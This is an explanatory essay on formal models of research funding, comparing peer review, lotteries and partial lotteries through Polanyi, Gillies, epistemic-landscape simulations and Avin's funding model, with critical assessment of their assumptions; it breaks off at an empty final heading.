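# Peer review versus lotteries in research funding: what formal models say about exploration

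## What do models of research funding compare, and why might chance help?

Research funders receive more proposals than they can pay for, and they have to choose before anyone knows what the work will find. Most use peer review, in which they ask other researchers to judge the proposals and then fund those that look best. Some philosophers and scientists have proposed allocating some or all of the money by lottery instead. Formal models, many of them computer simulations, compare peer review, lotteries and mixtures of the two by how much valuable knowledge a research community ends up with. By 2018, two programmes in New Zealand and one at Germany's Volkswagen Foundation were using a lottery as part of their selection, according to *Mavericks and Lotteries* (Avin, 2018).

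Avin's *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* distinguishes a project's "impact", the important truths it turns out to yield, from its "merit", the impact that people predict in advance. A funder can act only on merit. Modellers represent peer review as selection by estimated merit, which means funding the proposals that reviewers judge most promising. A pure lottery gives every eligible proposal the same chance, while a partial lottery uses review for some decisions and a draw for the rest. For example, *Funding Research Randomly*, a post on the philosophy blog Justice Everywhere, describes a partial lottery in which a committee rejects only the weakest applications and a draw picks the winners from the remainder.

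The comparison between peer review and lotteries rests on a trade-off between exploration (trying unfamiliar projects to learn what they are worth) and exploitation (working on projects that researchers already know are productive). A field that explores too little ends up, as Avin puts it, with the best theory of a bad lot, while one that explores too much wastes money on poorly vetted ideas. Reviewers who judge proposals by their similarity to past successes will tend to favour exploitation. The main reason to think chance might help is that a lottery does not have this bias.

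### What can a funder afford to lose?

The classic defence of letting scientific opinion decide is *The Republic of Science*, by the chemist turned philosopher Polanyi (1962). Polanyi divided scientific merit into plausibility, scientific value and originality. A contribution is plausible if it fits what scientists currently believe. Its scientific value depends on its accuracy, its importance for wider theory and the interest of its subject. Its originality is how surprising it is. Judging work by its plausibility and value encourages conformity, while rewarding originality encourages dissent, and Polanyi thought science needs this tension.

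Where the two conflict, however, Polanyi put plausibility first. In 1947 the distinguished physicist Lord Rayleigh published experiments that seemed to show hydrogen atoms passing surprisingly large energies to a metal wire. Other physicists could find no fault in the experiments, but they did not believe them and did not try to repeat them. Polanyi judged that they missed nothing. He thought grants should follow the same kind of opinion and favour "the most promising scientists and subjects". He conceded that opinion is sometimes wrong and that original work then suffers, but held that "these risks have to be taken", since only this discipline keeps out "cranks and dabblers". His defence holds only to the extent that opinion is the best available guide to merit.

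In his 2008 book *How Should Research Be Organised?*, Donald Gillies, a philosopher of science at University College London, attacked the Research Assessment Exercise, the British government's scheme for grading university research by peer review. According to Times Higher Education's review, *How Should Research be Organised?* (2009), one of his central worries was the error of giving a low rating to research that would have had excellent results. Gillies thought of using a lottery only in 2012, and he argued for it in *Selecting applications for funding* (2014).

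That argument begins with four research programmes that all aim at one problem. After twenty or thirty years, the third programme solves it and the other three turn out to have contributed nothing. Nobody could have known this at the start, and the third may well have looked the least promising. Reviewers are researchers themselves, and most believe that their own approach is best, which Gillies calls "researcher narcissism". If a funder picks reviewers more or less at random from the field, few of them will work on a minority programme, so its proposals will usually get unsympathetic reviewers. This bias comes from the combined effect of many ordinary preferences, even if no reviewer has a particular grudge against the programme.

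Gillies's example is Harald zur Hausen, who won a Nobel prize in 2008 for discovering that a papilloma virus causes a form of cervical cancer. In the early 1970s most researchers were looking for a herpes virus, and when zur Hausen voiced his doubts at a conference in 1972, the audience reportedly listened in stony silence. His German university paid for the work, so he never had to win a competitive grant for it. Gillies thinks a peer review in 1973 would have rated him very low, which is plausible. But this is one case, and Gillies chose it because the outsider turned out to be right. We can't tell from it, or from the Rayleigh episode, how often neglected programmes deserve their neglect.

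Gillies would still screen applications, though less strictly than Polanyi would. Staff would check that each application belongs to the field and that the applicants have the training or record to do research in it. They would then number the applications and choose at random, for example by rolling a die if there were six. This check excludes most cranks but not competent researchers with poor ideas. Gillies accepts this because he thinks nobody can reliably tell which ideas are poor.

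Whether a lottery does better than peer review depends on how often reviewers pick the rare breakthrough and how much it is worth. In an invented example, a funder can pay for 10 of 100 proposals. One would be a breakthrough worth *B* units. The other 99 are worth half a unit each on average, and the ten of these that reviewers like best are worth one unit each. If reviewers never pick the breakthrough, they fund those ten and get 10 units. A lottery gives every proposal a one in ten chance and yields *B*/10 + 4.95 units on average, so it does better once *B* exceeds about 50. But if reviewers pick the breakthrough even one time in ten, the lottery cannot do better at any value of *B*, because review then finds the breakthrough as often as chance does and chooses better among the rest.

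### Research as a map

Calculations like these treat each funding round separately, but in a real field, today's projects change what researchers and reviewers know later. To model that process, *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) adapts an idea from evolutionary biology and represents a research topic as a map, called an epistemic landscape. Each point on the map is a possible research project, defined by its question, instruments, methods of analysis and background theory. Similar projects are close together, and the height of a point is the project's significance, which is the value its results would have if somebody completed it now.

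This small example uses one of Weisberg and Muldoon's topics, how young children play pretend, with invented heights. Each row is a question, and each column is a method, from plain observation (1) to tightly controlled experiment (6).

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing alone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Playing with other children | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| Playing with adults | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 |

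A researcher who starts on the left and always moves to a better neighbouring square will reach the 3 in the second column and stay there, because every square around it is worth less. Reaching the 9 would mean crossing a valley of worthless projects. A landscape's ruggedness is the number of separate peaks and valleys it has. Small improvements always lead to the top of a smooth landscape with a single hill, but they often end on a minor peak when the landscape is rugged.

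Weisberg and Muldoon's own map has 101 by 101 squares, with edges that join up so that nobody can walk off it. Two smooth hills rise from a wide plain of zero significance. Simulated scientists start at random places on the plain and see only the ground close to them. Polanyi had compared science to a group of helpers assembling a jigsaw puzzle in sight of one another, each reacting to the last piece that somebody fitted. The simulation makes it possible to ask which way of reacting works best, and Weisberg and Muldoon tried three:

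- Hill climbers, which they call "controls", ignore everyone else. They walk on while the ground rises, step back and turn when it falls, and on level ground occasionally try a new direction.
- Followers look at the eight squares around them and move to one that somebody has already visited, if it is higher than their own. Failing that, they try an unvisited square.
- Mavericks look at the same eight squares but prefer those that nobody has visited, and they turn back if they find themselves going downhill.

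Ten mavericks found both summits in 99% of runs, after 80 turns on average. Ten hill climbers found both in 95 of 100 runs, but those successful runs took 6,075 turns on average. Ten followers never found both. Weisberg and Muldoon also measured the share of significant ground (all squares above zero) that at least one scientist had visited. A community of 400 followers stalled at 17%, while 400 mavericks covered 90% within 200 turns.

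The most quoted result is for mixed communities, where ten mavericks raised the coverage of a community of 400 followers to 28%. The gain was bigger than in a community of 100 followers, so Weisberg and Muldoon inferred that mavericks were opening paths which followers then used. They recommended a community of many followers with a few mavericks, but this also required assuming that mavericks cost more to support, which was not part of the simulation. Thoma pointed out in *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited* (2015) that without this assumption, Weisberg and Muldoon's own figures favoured a community of mavericks only.

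### What the critics found

In *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) read the original code and found that two of the three rules did not work as the original paper described. Hill climbers on the plain stood still 98% of the time. The rule for followers used "greater than or equal to" instead of "greater than", which made a lone follower move back and forth between the same two squares forever. When both rules were corrected, the ranking changed.

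| Ten scientists of one kind | Runs that found both summits (average turns), Weisberg and Muldoon | The same, Alexander and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hill climbers | 95% (6,075) | 100% (107) |
| Followers | 0% | 79% (123) |
| Mavericks | 99% (80) | 75% (121) |

The maverick figures also differ, although Alexander and colleagues found errors only in the other two rules. The hill climbers' lead was even clearer in larger communities, where 200 of them covered 89% of the significant ground in 500 turns, against 51% for mavericks and 29% for followers. Mavericks also no longer appeared to help followers. When Alexander and colleagues counted the two groups separately, 100 followers covered 23% of the significant ground on their own and 21% alongside 50 mavericks, so the whole gain came from ground the mavericks covered themselves. Weisberg and Muldoon had seen stuck followers start moving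 again, but most of those followers would not have been stuck under the rule as printed.

Thoma objected to the model's rules rather than its code. Followers in the 2009 model spend much of their time repeating finished work, which earns nothing in the simulation and which real scientists have little reason to do. Scientists in the model also see only the projects right next to their own, unlike real scientists. Thoma's alternative has explorers, who seek new ground, and extractors, who work close to earlier successes without duplicating them. In this model, a mixture of the two does better than a uniform community, provided that scientists know enough about work unlike their own and can move to it. The more flexible and informed they are, the more the mixture helps. The idea that a field gains from having both types therefore still has support under these conditions, although the first evidence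 for it failed.

For funding, the most important doubt is about the shape of the map. Drawing it as two smooth hills means assuming that a small change of method or theory makes only a small difference to a project's value. Pöyhönen (2016), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, argues that this is seldom true of real research. An experimental technique may be useful only with one particular method of analysis, and most fields contain dead ends, poor approaches that no small change can improve. Dead ends appear on the map as minor peaks. In Pöyhönen's model, learning from others and mixing types of researcher help only when the problems are hard enough.

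Alexander and colleagues tested ruggedness in another way, by describing a scientist's position as a string of yes-or-no beliefs, where the payoff from each belief depends on several others. When similar strings had unrelated payoffs, scientists who copied one another's improvements did no better than those who worked alone. When similar strings had similar payoffs, copying cut the search from about 995 steps to about 253 in one typical setting. Pöyhönen objects that this treats research as a search for one correct answer, whereas a landscape holds many complementary projects, and a community gathered on the highest peak would have no division of labour. The objection is a good one, but their main point still holds. Whether following success helps depends on how rugged the landscape is, and nobody has measured that for a real field.

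All these models also leave out the funder. Weisberg and Muldoon's scientists pay nothing for their research, succeed at every project they try and can move on any turn if their rule requires it. The lessons philosophers drew from this work, such as extra rewards for mavericks, are therefore about how scientists should choose projects. Avin objects that scientists don't control much of this choice. They can shape a proposal, partly to improve its chances of winning a grant, but most proposals fail and those projects never happen. A would-be maverick without a grant cannot move on the map, so Avin's own simulation adds a central funder that decides which scientists can move.

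## How does the best-known simulation set a lottery against peer review?

Each run of Avin's simulation tests one rule the central funder could use to choose whom to fund. The simulation began in Avin's doctoral thesis at the University of Cambridge, *Breaking the grant cycle* (Avin, 2014), which starts by questioning whether anyone knows enough about a project's potential when it is funded. Two more versions followed, in the book chapter *Funding Science by Lottery* (Avin, 2015) and the draft *Centralised Funding and the Division of Cognitive Labour* (Avin, 2016). Avin published the final version online in 2017 and in print in 2019.

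The scientists in this model are simpler than Weisberg and Muldoon's and interact less. They do not watch each other, share findings before a grant ends or follow different strategies. They affect one another only through the map and the funder, so apart from luck, any difference between two sets of runs comes from the funding rule. Each turn stands for a year, compared with a few months in the earlier models. Avin wrote and published new code instead of adapting the 2009 program, so the errors that Alexander and colleagues found do not carry over.

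### Building the map

The program makes a new landscape for every run:

1. It starts with a flat surface of square tiles.
2. It picks a random place, and random values for a hill's relative height and for its width in each of the two directions.
3. It adds a hill of that shape at that place.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the map has enough hills, and then scales all the heights so that the highest point matches a fixed maximum.

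Each hill is a bell curve in two dimensions, which mathematicians call a Gaussian. A hill with its centre at (*a*, *b*), height *h* and widths *s* and *t* adds this much to the significance of the tile at (*x*, *y*):

*h* × exp(−(*x* − *a*)² / 2*s*² − (*y* − *b*)² / 2*t*²)

The hill therefore adds *h* at its centre, about 61% of *h* one width away and about 14% two widths away. Where hills overlap, their heights add up.

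The final version has one hill for every 100 tiles, so a map of 100 by 100 tiles has 100 hills, compared with two on Weisberg and Muldoon's map of almost the same size. This makes the landscape much more rugged, in line with Pöyhönen's view of real research. It still has only two dimensions, while real projects can differ in many more ways. With more directions to move in, a researcher can more easily get from one peak to another without crossing a valley, so a two-dimensional map exaggerates how often researchers get stuck. Avin acknowledges this but thinks it matters less when newcomers keep arriving in other places. That happens only under funding rules that let such newcomers in, so the simplification may favour those rules.

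The program then places one researcher for every 200 tiles, or 50 on the 100 by 100 map. Each starts on a random tile with a grant that has between two and seven years left. All of them are hill climbers, meaning that when a grant ends, the researcher looks at the eight surrounding tiles and proposes to move to the highest. Avin justifies the short step by treating the tiles as coarse, so that moving even one tile means a sizeable change in a laboratory's equipment and methods.

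In the model, every researcher is equally able and every project succeeds. The model therefore represents funders that choose between projects, such as the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in the United States. Avin does not extend the results to the minority of funders that prefer to fund particular researchers, such as the Wellcome Trust.

### One year of funding

Each simulated year has the same four steps:

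1. Every researcher's remaining time falls by one year.
2. Researchers whose time has run out deliver their results, which adds the significance of their tile to a running total. They then propose their next project.
3. They join a pool of candidates, along with newcomers whom the program puts on random tiles.
4. The funder picks as many candidates as there were grants that ended. The winners start work, and the losers leave the simulation for good.

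The simulation adds enough newcomers to make the candidate pool as large as the whole research community. If grants last five years on average, about ten of the 50 researchers on a 100 by 100 map reach the end of their grants each year. Forty newcomers join them, and ten of these 50 candidates win funding, a success rate of 20%. That is close to the rate in many real schemes and well above the rate in some.

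Avin compares the totals after 50 simulated years, averaged over five runs for each rule and setting. The number of grants is the same under every rule, so the rules differ only in which projects get funded. On the 100 by 100 map, the funder pays for about 500 projects, which can cover at most a twentieth of the tiles.

Avin compares five of them:

- Under "best", the funder knows the significance of every tile and picks the highest candidates. No real funder could do this, so it serves as a benchmark.
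- Under "best_visible", which stands for peer review, the funder first rejects every candidate whose project is too unlike past and present work. It then picks the highest of those that remain.
- Under "lotto", the funder draws winners from the whole pool at random. This is a pure lottery.
- Under "oldboys", there are no newcomers and no selection. The original researchers keep their funding for all 50 years.
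- Under "triage", the funder awards half the grants as in best_visible and draws the other half at random from the candidates that best_visible would reject as unfamiliar.

Whether a project counts as familiar depends on the vision range. The whole map is invisible at first, and each project that starts permanently reveals the tiles up to two steps around it, twice as far as a researcher can move. Inside the visible area, the simulated reviewers know the exact significance of every tile. Avin calls this optimistic, because no real panel has gathered everything that past and present researchers know. Outside the visible area, the reviewers know nothing, which is pessimistic, since real reviewers can usually make at least a rough guess about unfamiliar work.

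An invented round with two grants and ten candidates makes the rules easier to compare:

| Candidate | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returning or new | returning | returning | new | new | new | new | new | new | new | new |
| Significance | 6 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 9 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Visible to reviewers | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no |

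The all-knowing benchmark funds E and F, which are worth 17 units together. Peer review funds C and A, which are worth 13. Triage funds C and one of the six invisible candidates, who are worth 4 units on average, so its expected total is 11. The lottery's expected total is 8, and oldboys, which keeps funding A and B, also yields 8.

In this round peer review beats both the lottery and triage. It usually will when the visible tiles include good projects, because it never funds a tile known to be worthless. If a lottery does better over 50 years, the reason must be what happens between rounds.

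### How discoveries change the map

Avin lets the significance of projects change as research goes on, because in science a discovery counts only once. If the map never changed, each researcher with steady funding would climb to the nearest peak and keep collecting the same value there, as the hill climbers do in Weisberg and Muldoon's model.

The historical case behind this is the discovery of the structure of DNA, which Avin recounts in *Funding Science by Lottery*. In 1944 Oswald Avery showed that purified DNA could pass a trait from one bacterium to another. Biologists heard about the result, but few concluded that genes are made of DNA. They believed that its four building blocks repeated in a pattern too simple to carry genetic information, and most expected genes to be proteins. Over the next few years Erwin Chargaff found that the proportions of the building blocks differ between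 species. This work in biochemistry raised the value of an experiment in genetics. When Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase did an experiment similar to Avery's in 1952, it persuaded biologists and turned genetics towards DNA. Watson and Crick published the double helix a year later.

The simulation has three kinds of change:

- When a researcher finishes a project, its significance drops to zero. Anyone who finishes the same project later adds nothing.
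- When a researcher makes a major discovery, nearby projects lose some of their significance, because their results would now be less surprising.
- A major discovery also opens a new avenue of research. The program adds a new hill, with a random shape, at a random place on the map.

A discovery is major if the project's significance is above 0.7 of the highest value on the map. If the highest point in the invented round is worth 10, E and F count as major discoveries, but C, at exactly 7, does not. Suppose E and F are close together and E finishes first. F will then add less than 8 units, although a funder with perfect knowledge chose it for being worth 8. This benchmark is based on each project's current value and does not account for how other grants will change it. It also does not spread researchers out, since none of the rules takes account of where other people are already working.

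The first kind of change, in which a finished project loses significance, is the easiest to defend. Avin removes all of the project's significance, arguing that a grant lasts for years, long enough to get most of what the project has to offer. Pöyhönen's model also reduces it, but only by a fraction.

The other two are harder to judge. Together they lower the value of places where researchers have just succeeded and raise it in places that are usually far away, which helps any rule that spreads grants widely. Avin acknowledges that this favours diversity and that researchers still need to establish how common and how large such effects are. The threshold of 0.7 is not based on data either.

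The DNA case only partly supports the third change. It shows that a discovery in one area can raise the value of work in another, but the experiment that became more valuable resembled one that Avery had published eight years earlier. On Avin's map, it would have been close to a finished project and therefore visible to reviewers. A new hill at a random place will more often appear where reviewers cannot see it, which is when a lottery is most useful.

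### Large maps and small ones

Avin ran the final version on maps of several sizes, first with only the drop to zero and then with all three kinds of change. The choice of rule made a clear difference on maps of 100 by 100 tiles or larger.

With only the drop to zero, the all-knowing benchmark collected the most, although its lead over the next best rule varied. When Avin added the other two changes, the benchmark lost that lead on large maps. The lottery and triage did about as well, within the variation between runs, while peer review and oldboys did worse. Knowing exactly what every proposal was worth at the time therefore gave the funder no measurable advantage over drawing names on these maps. This result depends more than the others on the two changes with the least evidence behind them.

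The 2015 and 2016 versions had all three changes from the start, and each compared a small map with a large one. In the table, "peer review" means `best_visible` and "benchmark" means `best`.

| Version | Map | Ranking with all three changes |
|---|---|---|
| *Funding Science by Lottery* | 50 × 50 | Triage and peer review ahead of the lottery |
| *Funding Science by Lottery* | 200 × 200 | Triage and the lottery ahead of peer review |
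| *Centralised Funding and the Division of Cognitive Labour* | 50 × 50 | Benchmark first; the other three close together, with the lottery slightly behind |
| *Centralised Funding and the Division of Cognitive Labour* | 500 × 500 | Benchmark first; the lottery far ahead of peer review and oldboys |
| Avin, final version | Large maps | Benchmark, lottery and triage about level; peer review and oldboys behind |

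The lottery beats peer review on a large map in all three versions, and it loses that advantage on a small map in the two earlier ones. The versions differ in where the benchmark ranks, and in 2016 it still led on both maps. Five runs per setting are enough to show a big gap but too few to rank rules that finish close together.

On the small 2016 map, peer review also did slightly worse than oldboys, which involves no choices. Avin suggests this is probably because reviewers crowd researchers around the most promising projects, so one breakthrough scoops everyone nearby and devalues their work. Under oldboys, researchers stay scattered because they start at random places and never move far.

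*Centralised Funding and the Division of Cognitive Labour* attributes the large-map result to new hills mostly appearing outside the visible area, where only the lottery among the three realistic rules can reach them. On a small map more of the ground is visible, so reviewers are more likely to notice a new hill.

This explanation fits the 2016 version because Avin set the number of researchers to the size of the landscape raised to the power of 3/4, which leaves fewer researchers per tile on larger maps. If size means the number of tiles, the small map has about 350 researchers, or one for every 7 tiles, and the large map has about 11,200, or one for every 22. (If size means the length of a side, both maps have far fewer researchers, and the number per tile falls even faster as the map grows.) Each project in that version made only the three-by-three square around it visible. Researchers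 placed at random would therefore reveal about 70% of the small map to reviewers at the start, but only about a third of the large one.

The final version removes this difference by giving every map one researcher per 200 tiles. A vision range of two tiles covers 21 tiles around each project, so the researchers reveal about a tenth of the map at the start, whatever its size. Avin still explains the results by saying that explorers matter more when there is more landscape relative to the size of the community, but in these runs the amount of landscape per researcher is fixed.

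Map size could also matter for two other reasons. First, results on small maps may be noisy. At the final version's densities, a map of 50 by 50 tiles would have 25 hills and about 12 researchers, and luck in where they fell could easily hide a difference between two rules. Second, the totals grow with the map. A map with four times the area has four times as many researchers, so the gap between two rules would be about four times wider even if the percentage difference stayed the same. In either case, the lottery still beats peer review on large maps at these settings, but it is less clear that funders should look at the size of a field as such. The number of researchers relative to the ground to be covered, and how much of that ground reviewers can judge, may matter more.

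It is also hard to say how large a real field is. A 100 by 100 map represents 10,000 distinct proposals on one topic. Avin concedes that this is too many for a narrow specialism, but thinks it is if anything too few for a topic as broad as the search for new cancer therapies, which a single review panel may handle. Links between disciplines can also join several topics into a larger map. Avin's guess is reasonable, but nobody has counted the distinct proposals in a real field, and the total would depend on how different two proposals must be to count as distinct. Avin warns against basing policy directly on one idealised model.

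Triage avoids part of this problem because a funder can use it without knowing how large its field is. *Funding Science by Lottery* tests triage because a pure lottery wastes information and may fund a project that reviewers can see is worthless. Under triage, reviewers choose among the projects they can judge, and a lottery chooses among the rest. This was among the better rules on both the small map and the large one. Each unfamiliar project that wins the draw also makes the tiles around it visible, so reviewers can choose among those tiles in later years.

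Avin reports that triage and the pure lottery perform about equally well on large maps with all three changes. For those maps, *Is Lottery a Better Way of Resource Distribution Than Baseline Funding?* (Sakamoto, 2023) slightly overstates Avin's results when it calls triage the best rule apart from the benchmark. The better argument for triage is that it also does well on small maps, where the pure lottery does worse. Avin tested only an equal split, so the results do not show what share of grants the draw should decide.

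### Steady results and repeat grants

A funder may care about more than the total after 50 years, because public agencies have to justify their budgets every year, sometimes grant by grant. A rule with a good total could still produce many embarrassing failures along the way. Avin therefore looked at how much individual contributions varied under each rule on a map of 150 by 150 tiles.

When the drop to zero was the only change, peer review protected the funder against poor projects better than the lottery did. With all three changes, Avin describes this advantage as gone in one place and as small in another. The cause may again be crowding, which hurt peer review on the small map of 2016. When funded projects are close together, one major discovery lowers the value of several others that the funder has already paid for. Avin suggests that this could make governing science one project at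 a time counterproductive, but the argument holds only if the second and third kinds of change are about as strong in real life as in the simulation.

The last experiment measured how often researchers won another grant after one ended. Avin's rather cynical reason for measuring this is that if nobody can easily compare the quality of the research an agency funded with that of the research it turned down, the agency could praise its past grants and renew them. It would then prefer a rule with a high renewal rate. The oldboys rule renews every grant by design. Peer review also had a high renewal rate, while the lottery, triage and the benchmark had low ones. The rules that renewed the fewest grants also collected the most significance.

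The settings of the model explain much of this. Under the lottery, a returning researcher has the same chance as anyone else in the pool, about one in five, so about four out of five leave after a single grant. On a 100 by 100 map, about ten returning researchers and 40 newcomers apply in the first rounds. Under peer review, a proposal must first be on visible ground. Returning researchers always pass this test because they propose to move only one tile. Newcomers are at random places, and only about a tenth of the map is visible, so around four of them pass. The reviewers then have to fill ten places from about 14 candidates, so they must renew at least six of the ten old grants even if they prefer every visible newcomer.

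Real panels have more choice. They turn down most of the proposals they receive, including many on subjects they know well. The simulated reviewers have so little choice because the model places newcomers at random. As Sakamoto objects, most real newcomers have trained in an existing laboratory and would start near its work. If more of the simulated newcomers started on subjects the reviewers know, the reviewers would have better projects to choose from and the renewal rate would fall. These newcomers would also bring less novelty to the lottery.

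The benchmark's low renewal rate is more informative, because the benchmark can choose any project, visible or not. A funder that knew the value of every project would still drop most researchers after one grant, since their discoveries have used up or devalued nearby topics and somebody elsewhere usually has a better proposal. Avin concludes that newcomers, who have less invested in old ideas and equipment, are more likely to work on neglected topics, and that a funder loses something by favouring experience.

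However, the simulation includes the benefits of frequent turnover but not the harms. Its researchers don't improve with practice, so nothing is lost when a newcomer replaces an experienced one. In *Funding Science by Lottery*, Avin describes several harms. Skills that people pass on only by working together would disappear, and expensive equipment would stand idle while new laboratories bought their own. A researcher who found something surprising in the last months of a grant might have no money to follow it up, and talented people might choose more secure careers. Avin regards these as technical problems that well-designed institutions could solve, but solving them would cost money, and the simulation leaves out that expense.

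## Why does choosing the best-looking projects lose, and when does it win?

Avin's simulated reviewers never misjudge a project they can see, yet they lose to a lottery on large maps. They may lose because they cannot see far, researchers use up the good projects close to past work, and new hills mostly appear elsewhere. It may also matter that newcomers start at random places, so the lottery always has unfamiliar projects to draw from.

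The right remedy depends on which of these matters more. If short sight is the main problem, a funder might do better to find reviewers with broader knowledge. If the result depends on newcomers arriving from everywhere, a lottery would achieve little in a field where newcomers all train in the same few laboratories.

### What the experiments varied

The final version of the model tests some of these features and holds others fixed.

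| Feature | What Avin tried |
|---|---|
| How far reviewers can see | Several vision ranges on one size of map |
| A finished project loses all its significance | The same in every run |
| A major discovery devalues nearby projects and adds a hill elsewhere | Both off in some runs, both on in others |
| Newcomers start at random places | The same in every run |
| Size of the map | Several sizes, always with one researcher per 200 tiles |
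| Ruggedness | One hill per 100 tiles at the start of every run |

With a vision range of two tiles, peer review in this model selects very little on merit, because so few candidates are eligible that the reviewers fund most of them. In practice, they fund projects near earlier work, while the lottery funds projects everywhere. Which method does better then depends largely on whether explored or unexplored areas are more valuable, and all three of Avin's changes favour unexplored areas.

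The effects of a major discovery clearly matter, since the all-knowing benchmark lost its lead on large maps when Avin added them. But Avin added both at once, so the runs cannot show whether the loss of value near a discovery or the appearance of new hills matters more. *Centralised Funding and the Division of Cognitive Labour* attributes the lottery's success to the new hills. This is plausible, because reviewers who can see a tenth of the map will miss the centres of about nine in ten new hills, although they may see the slopes of a wide one. Running the model with only one effect would test the explanation.

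Little direct evidence shows that real fields exhaust familiar topics. Avin (2018), in *Policy Considerations for Random Allocation of Research Funds*, discusses a survey of applicants to Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council, in which resubmitted proposals succeeded less often than new ones. Avin suggests that many of the resubmissions were weak projects on familiar topics, and that such topics, once exhausted, rarely regain their value because that takes a breakthrough. However, the weakness of the proposals would by itself explain the result, whether or not the field was running out of ideas.

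Avin concedes that the random starting places Sakamoto objects to are probably unrealistic. The lottery probably depends on this assumption more than peer review does, because it can fund work in distant areas only if somebody proposes it, and in the model frequent turnover guarantees that somebody will.

Avin never varied ruggedness either. The program lets a user choose the number of hills, but every comparison of funding rules in the final version starts with the same density of hills. The lottery's advantage was therefore found on only one fairly rugged kind of landscape. These comparisons do not show that lotteries do better as landscapes become more rugged, or that peer review would win on a smooth one.

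Varying the number of hills would not fully settle the matter, because the simulated reviewers know the exact value of every tile within their vision range, however rugged the landscape is. Real reviewers have to infer a proposal's value from similar work, which is harder when similar projects differ in value. Ruggedness in a real field would therefore probably shorten the vision range as well, but in the model the two are independent.

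### How far must reviewers see?

Avin ran the rules on a map of 150 by 150 tiles, with all three kinds of change, and increased the vision range in steps to find out how far reviewers need to see. The table also gives the number of tiles each project reveals and roughly how much of the map is visible at the start, both calculated from the model's settings.

| Vision range | Tiles revealed by each project | Map visible at the start | Result |
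|---|---|---|---|
| 2 tiles | 21 | 10% | Lottery ahead of peer review |
| 3 tiles | 37 | 17% | Lottery ahead of peer review |
| 4 tiles | 69 | 29% | Triage ahead of peer review |
| 5 tiles | 97 | 38% | Triage ahead of peer review |

Peer review improved relative to the lottery as reviewers' range of vision grew, and Avin accepts that a range beyond three tiles could undermine some of the earlier results. Triage kept its advantage over peer review at longer ranges than the lottery did, partly because reviewers choose half its grants, so it also gains when they see further.

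Avin adds that selection by merit performs best under full vision, citing the results of the all-knowing benchmark. But with all three changes, even that benchmark only matched the lottery on large maps. In those conditions, better vision should allow peer review to match the lottery, but there is less reason to expect it to do much better.

A longer range helps reviewers notice more of the new hills and gives them more candidates to choose from. On this map they fill about 22 places a year, at first from about 31 visible candidates with a range of two tiles and about 57 with a range of five. Some of the loss that seems to come from a short range may therefore come from having to accept most of the eligible proposals. Real panels do not have to do that, so the model probably overstates the loss for them.

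### Is two tiles a realistic range?

Avin bases the range of two tiles on an experiment with real reviewers, reported in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016). The experiment took place at a US medical school that had invited research ideas on diseases of the hormone system. The school received 150 short proposals, and 142 of its researchers agreed to review them. Each scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them, which produced 2,130 scores.

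A librarian gave each proposal keywords from a standard medical vocabulary. Boudreau and colleagues then ranked the proposals by novelty, measured as the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in a published article. Reviewers' scores rose with novelty at first and then fell, mostly among the most novel fifth of proposals.

Avin turns this pattern into distances on the map in several steps:

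1. Proposals score highest when about half their keywords are new, and scores collapse when more than 70% are new.
2. Researchers who know this will make each proposal between 30% and 50% different from their last one.
3. A researcher moves one tile at a time, so neighbouring tiles are 50% to 70% similar.
4. Projects two tiles apart are therefore 25% to 50% similar, and projects three tiles apart are 6% to 25% similar.
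5. Reviewers reject anything less than 30% similar to past work, so they will not fund a project three or more tiles away.

The figures for three tiles are wrong. If neighbouring tiles are 50% to 70% similar, projects three tiles apart are 12.5% to 34% similar, and the range of 6% to 25% belongs to projects four tiles apart. A project three tiles away can therefore pass the 30% test if neighbouring tiles are 70% similar, but if they are only 50% similar, a project two tiles away already fails. Avin's reasoning thus supports a range of anywhere from one to three tiles. By itself, this correction changes little, since the lottery beat peer review at both two and three tiles.

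A more serious problem is that the novelty scale is a percentile rank, not the share of keywords that are new. A proposal at 70% is more novel than about 70% of the others, but most of its keyword pairs may still be familiar. The keywords all come from an existing list. The experiment therefore does not measure how much researchers change their topics from one proposal to the next, and the 50% to 70% similarity between neighbouring tiles does not follow from it. The range of two tiles is an assumption, and nobody knows whether real reviewers' range is closer to two tiles or to five.

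The experiment gives some support to the broader idea that reviewers mark down very unfamiliar work. Boudreau and colleagues estimated that the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points less than the least novel one if the two were otherwise alike. They adjusted for topic, the author's publication record and features of the text, which they could do for only 689 scores, covering about 49 proposals. Without adjustment, the gap was 0.25 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The adjusted figure may isolate the effect of novelty, as they argue, but a funder's choices depend on the actual scores, and the most novel proposals' actual scores were not clearly lower overall.

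Boudreau and colleagues also could not observe how good the proposals were. Very novel ideas may be worse on average, in which case the lower scores would be right. They think misjudgement is more likely, because experts tend to go wrong when they apply their knowledge outside the area where they learned it.

Reviewers disagreed no more about novel proposals than about ordinary ones, which Avin takes as a sign that unfamiliarity produces bias rather than uncertainty. If so, adding reviewers would not help, because they would share the bias. This bias differs from the blindness in the model, because a reviewer who takes two points off every unusual proposal may still rank those proposals correctly against each other. A lottery would throw that ranking away. The funder could instead try to correct the bias, and Boudreau and colleagues suggest coaching reviewers and telling them how novel each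 proposal is. But it is hard to know how large the correction should be without knowing the proposals' true quality.

Boudreau and colleagues also report a result that appears to conflict with Gillies's account of peer review. Gillies expects reviewers to favour their own approach, but reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own research, with a difference of about one point between the closest and most distant reviewers. Boudreau and colleagues think experts notice more flaws. The result does not refute Gillies, because closeness was measured by shared keywords, and two rival programmes on the same disease would share many of them, so a reviewer counted as close could be a rival or an ally. It does suggest that a bias against novelty need not come from reviewers protecting their own work.

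### How long can the funder wait?

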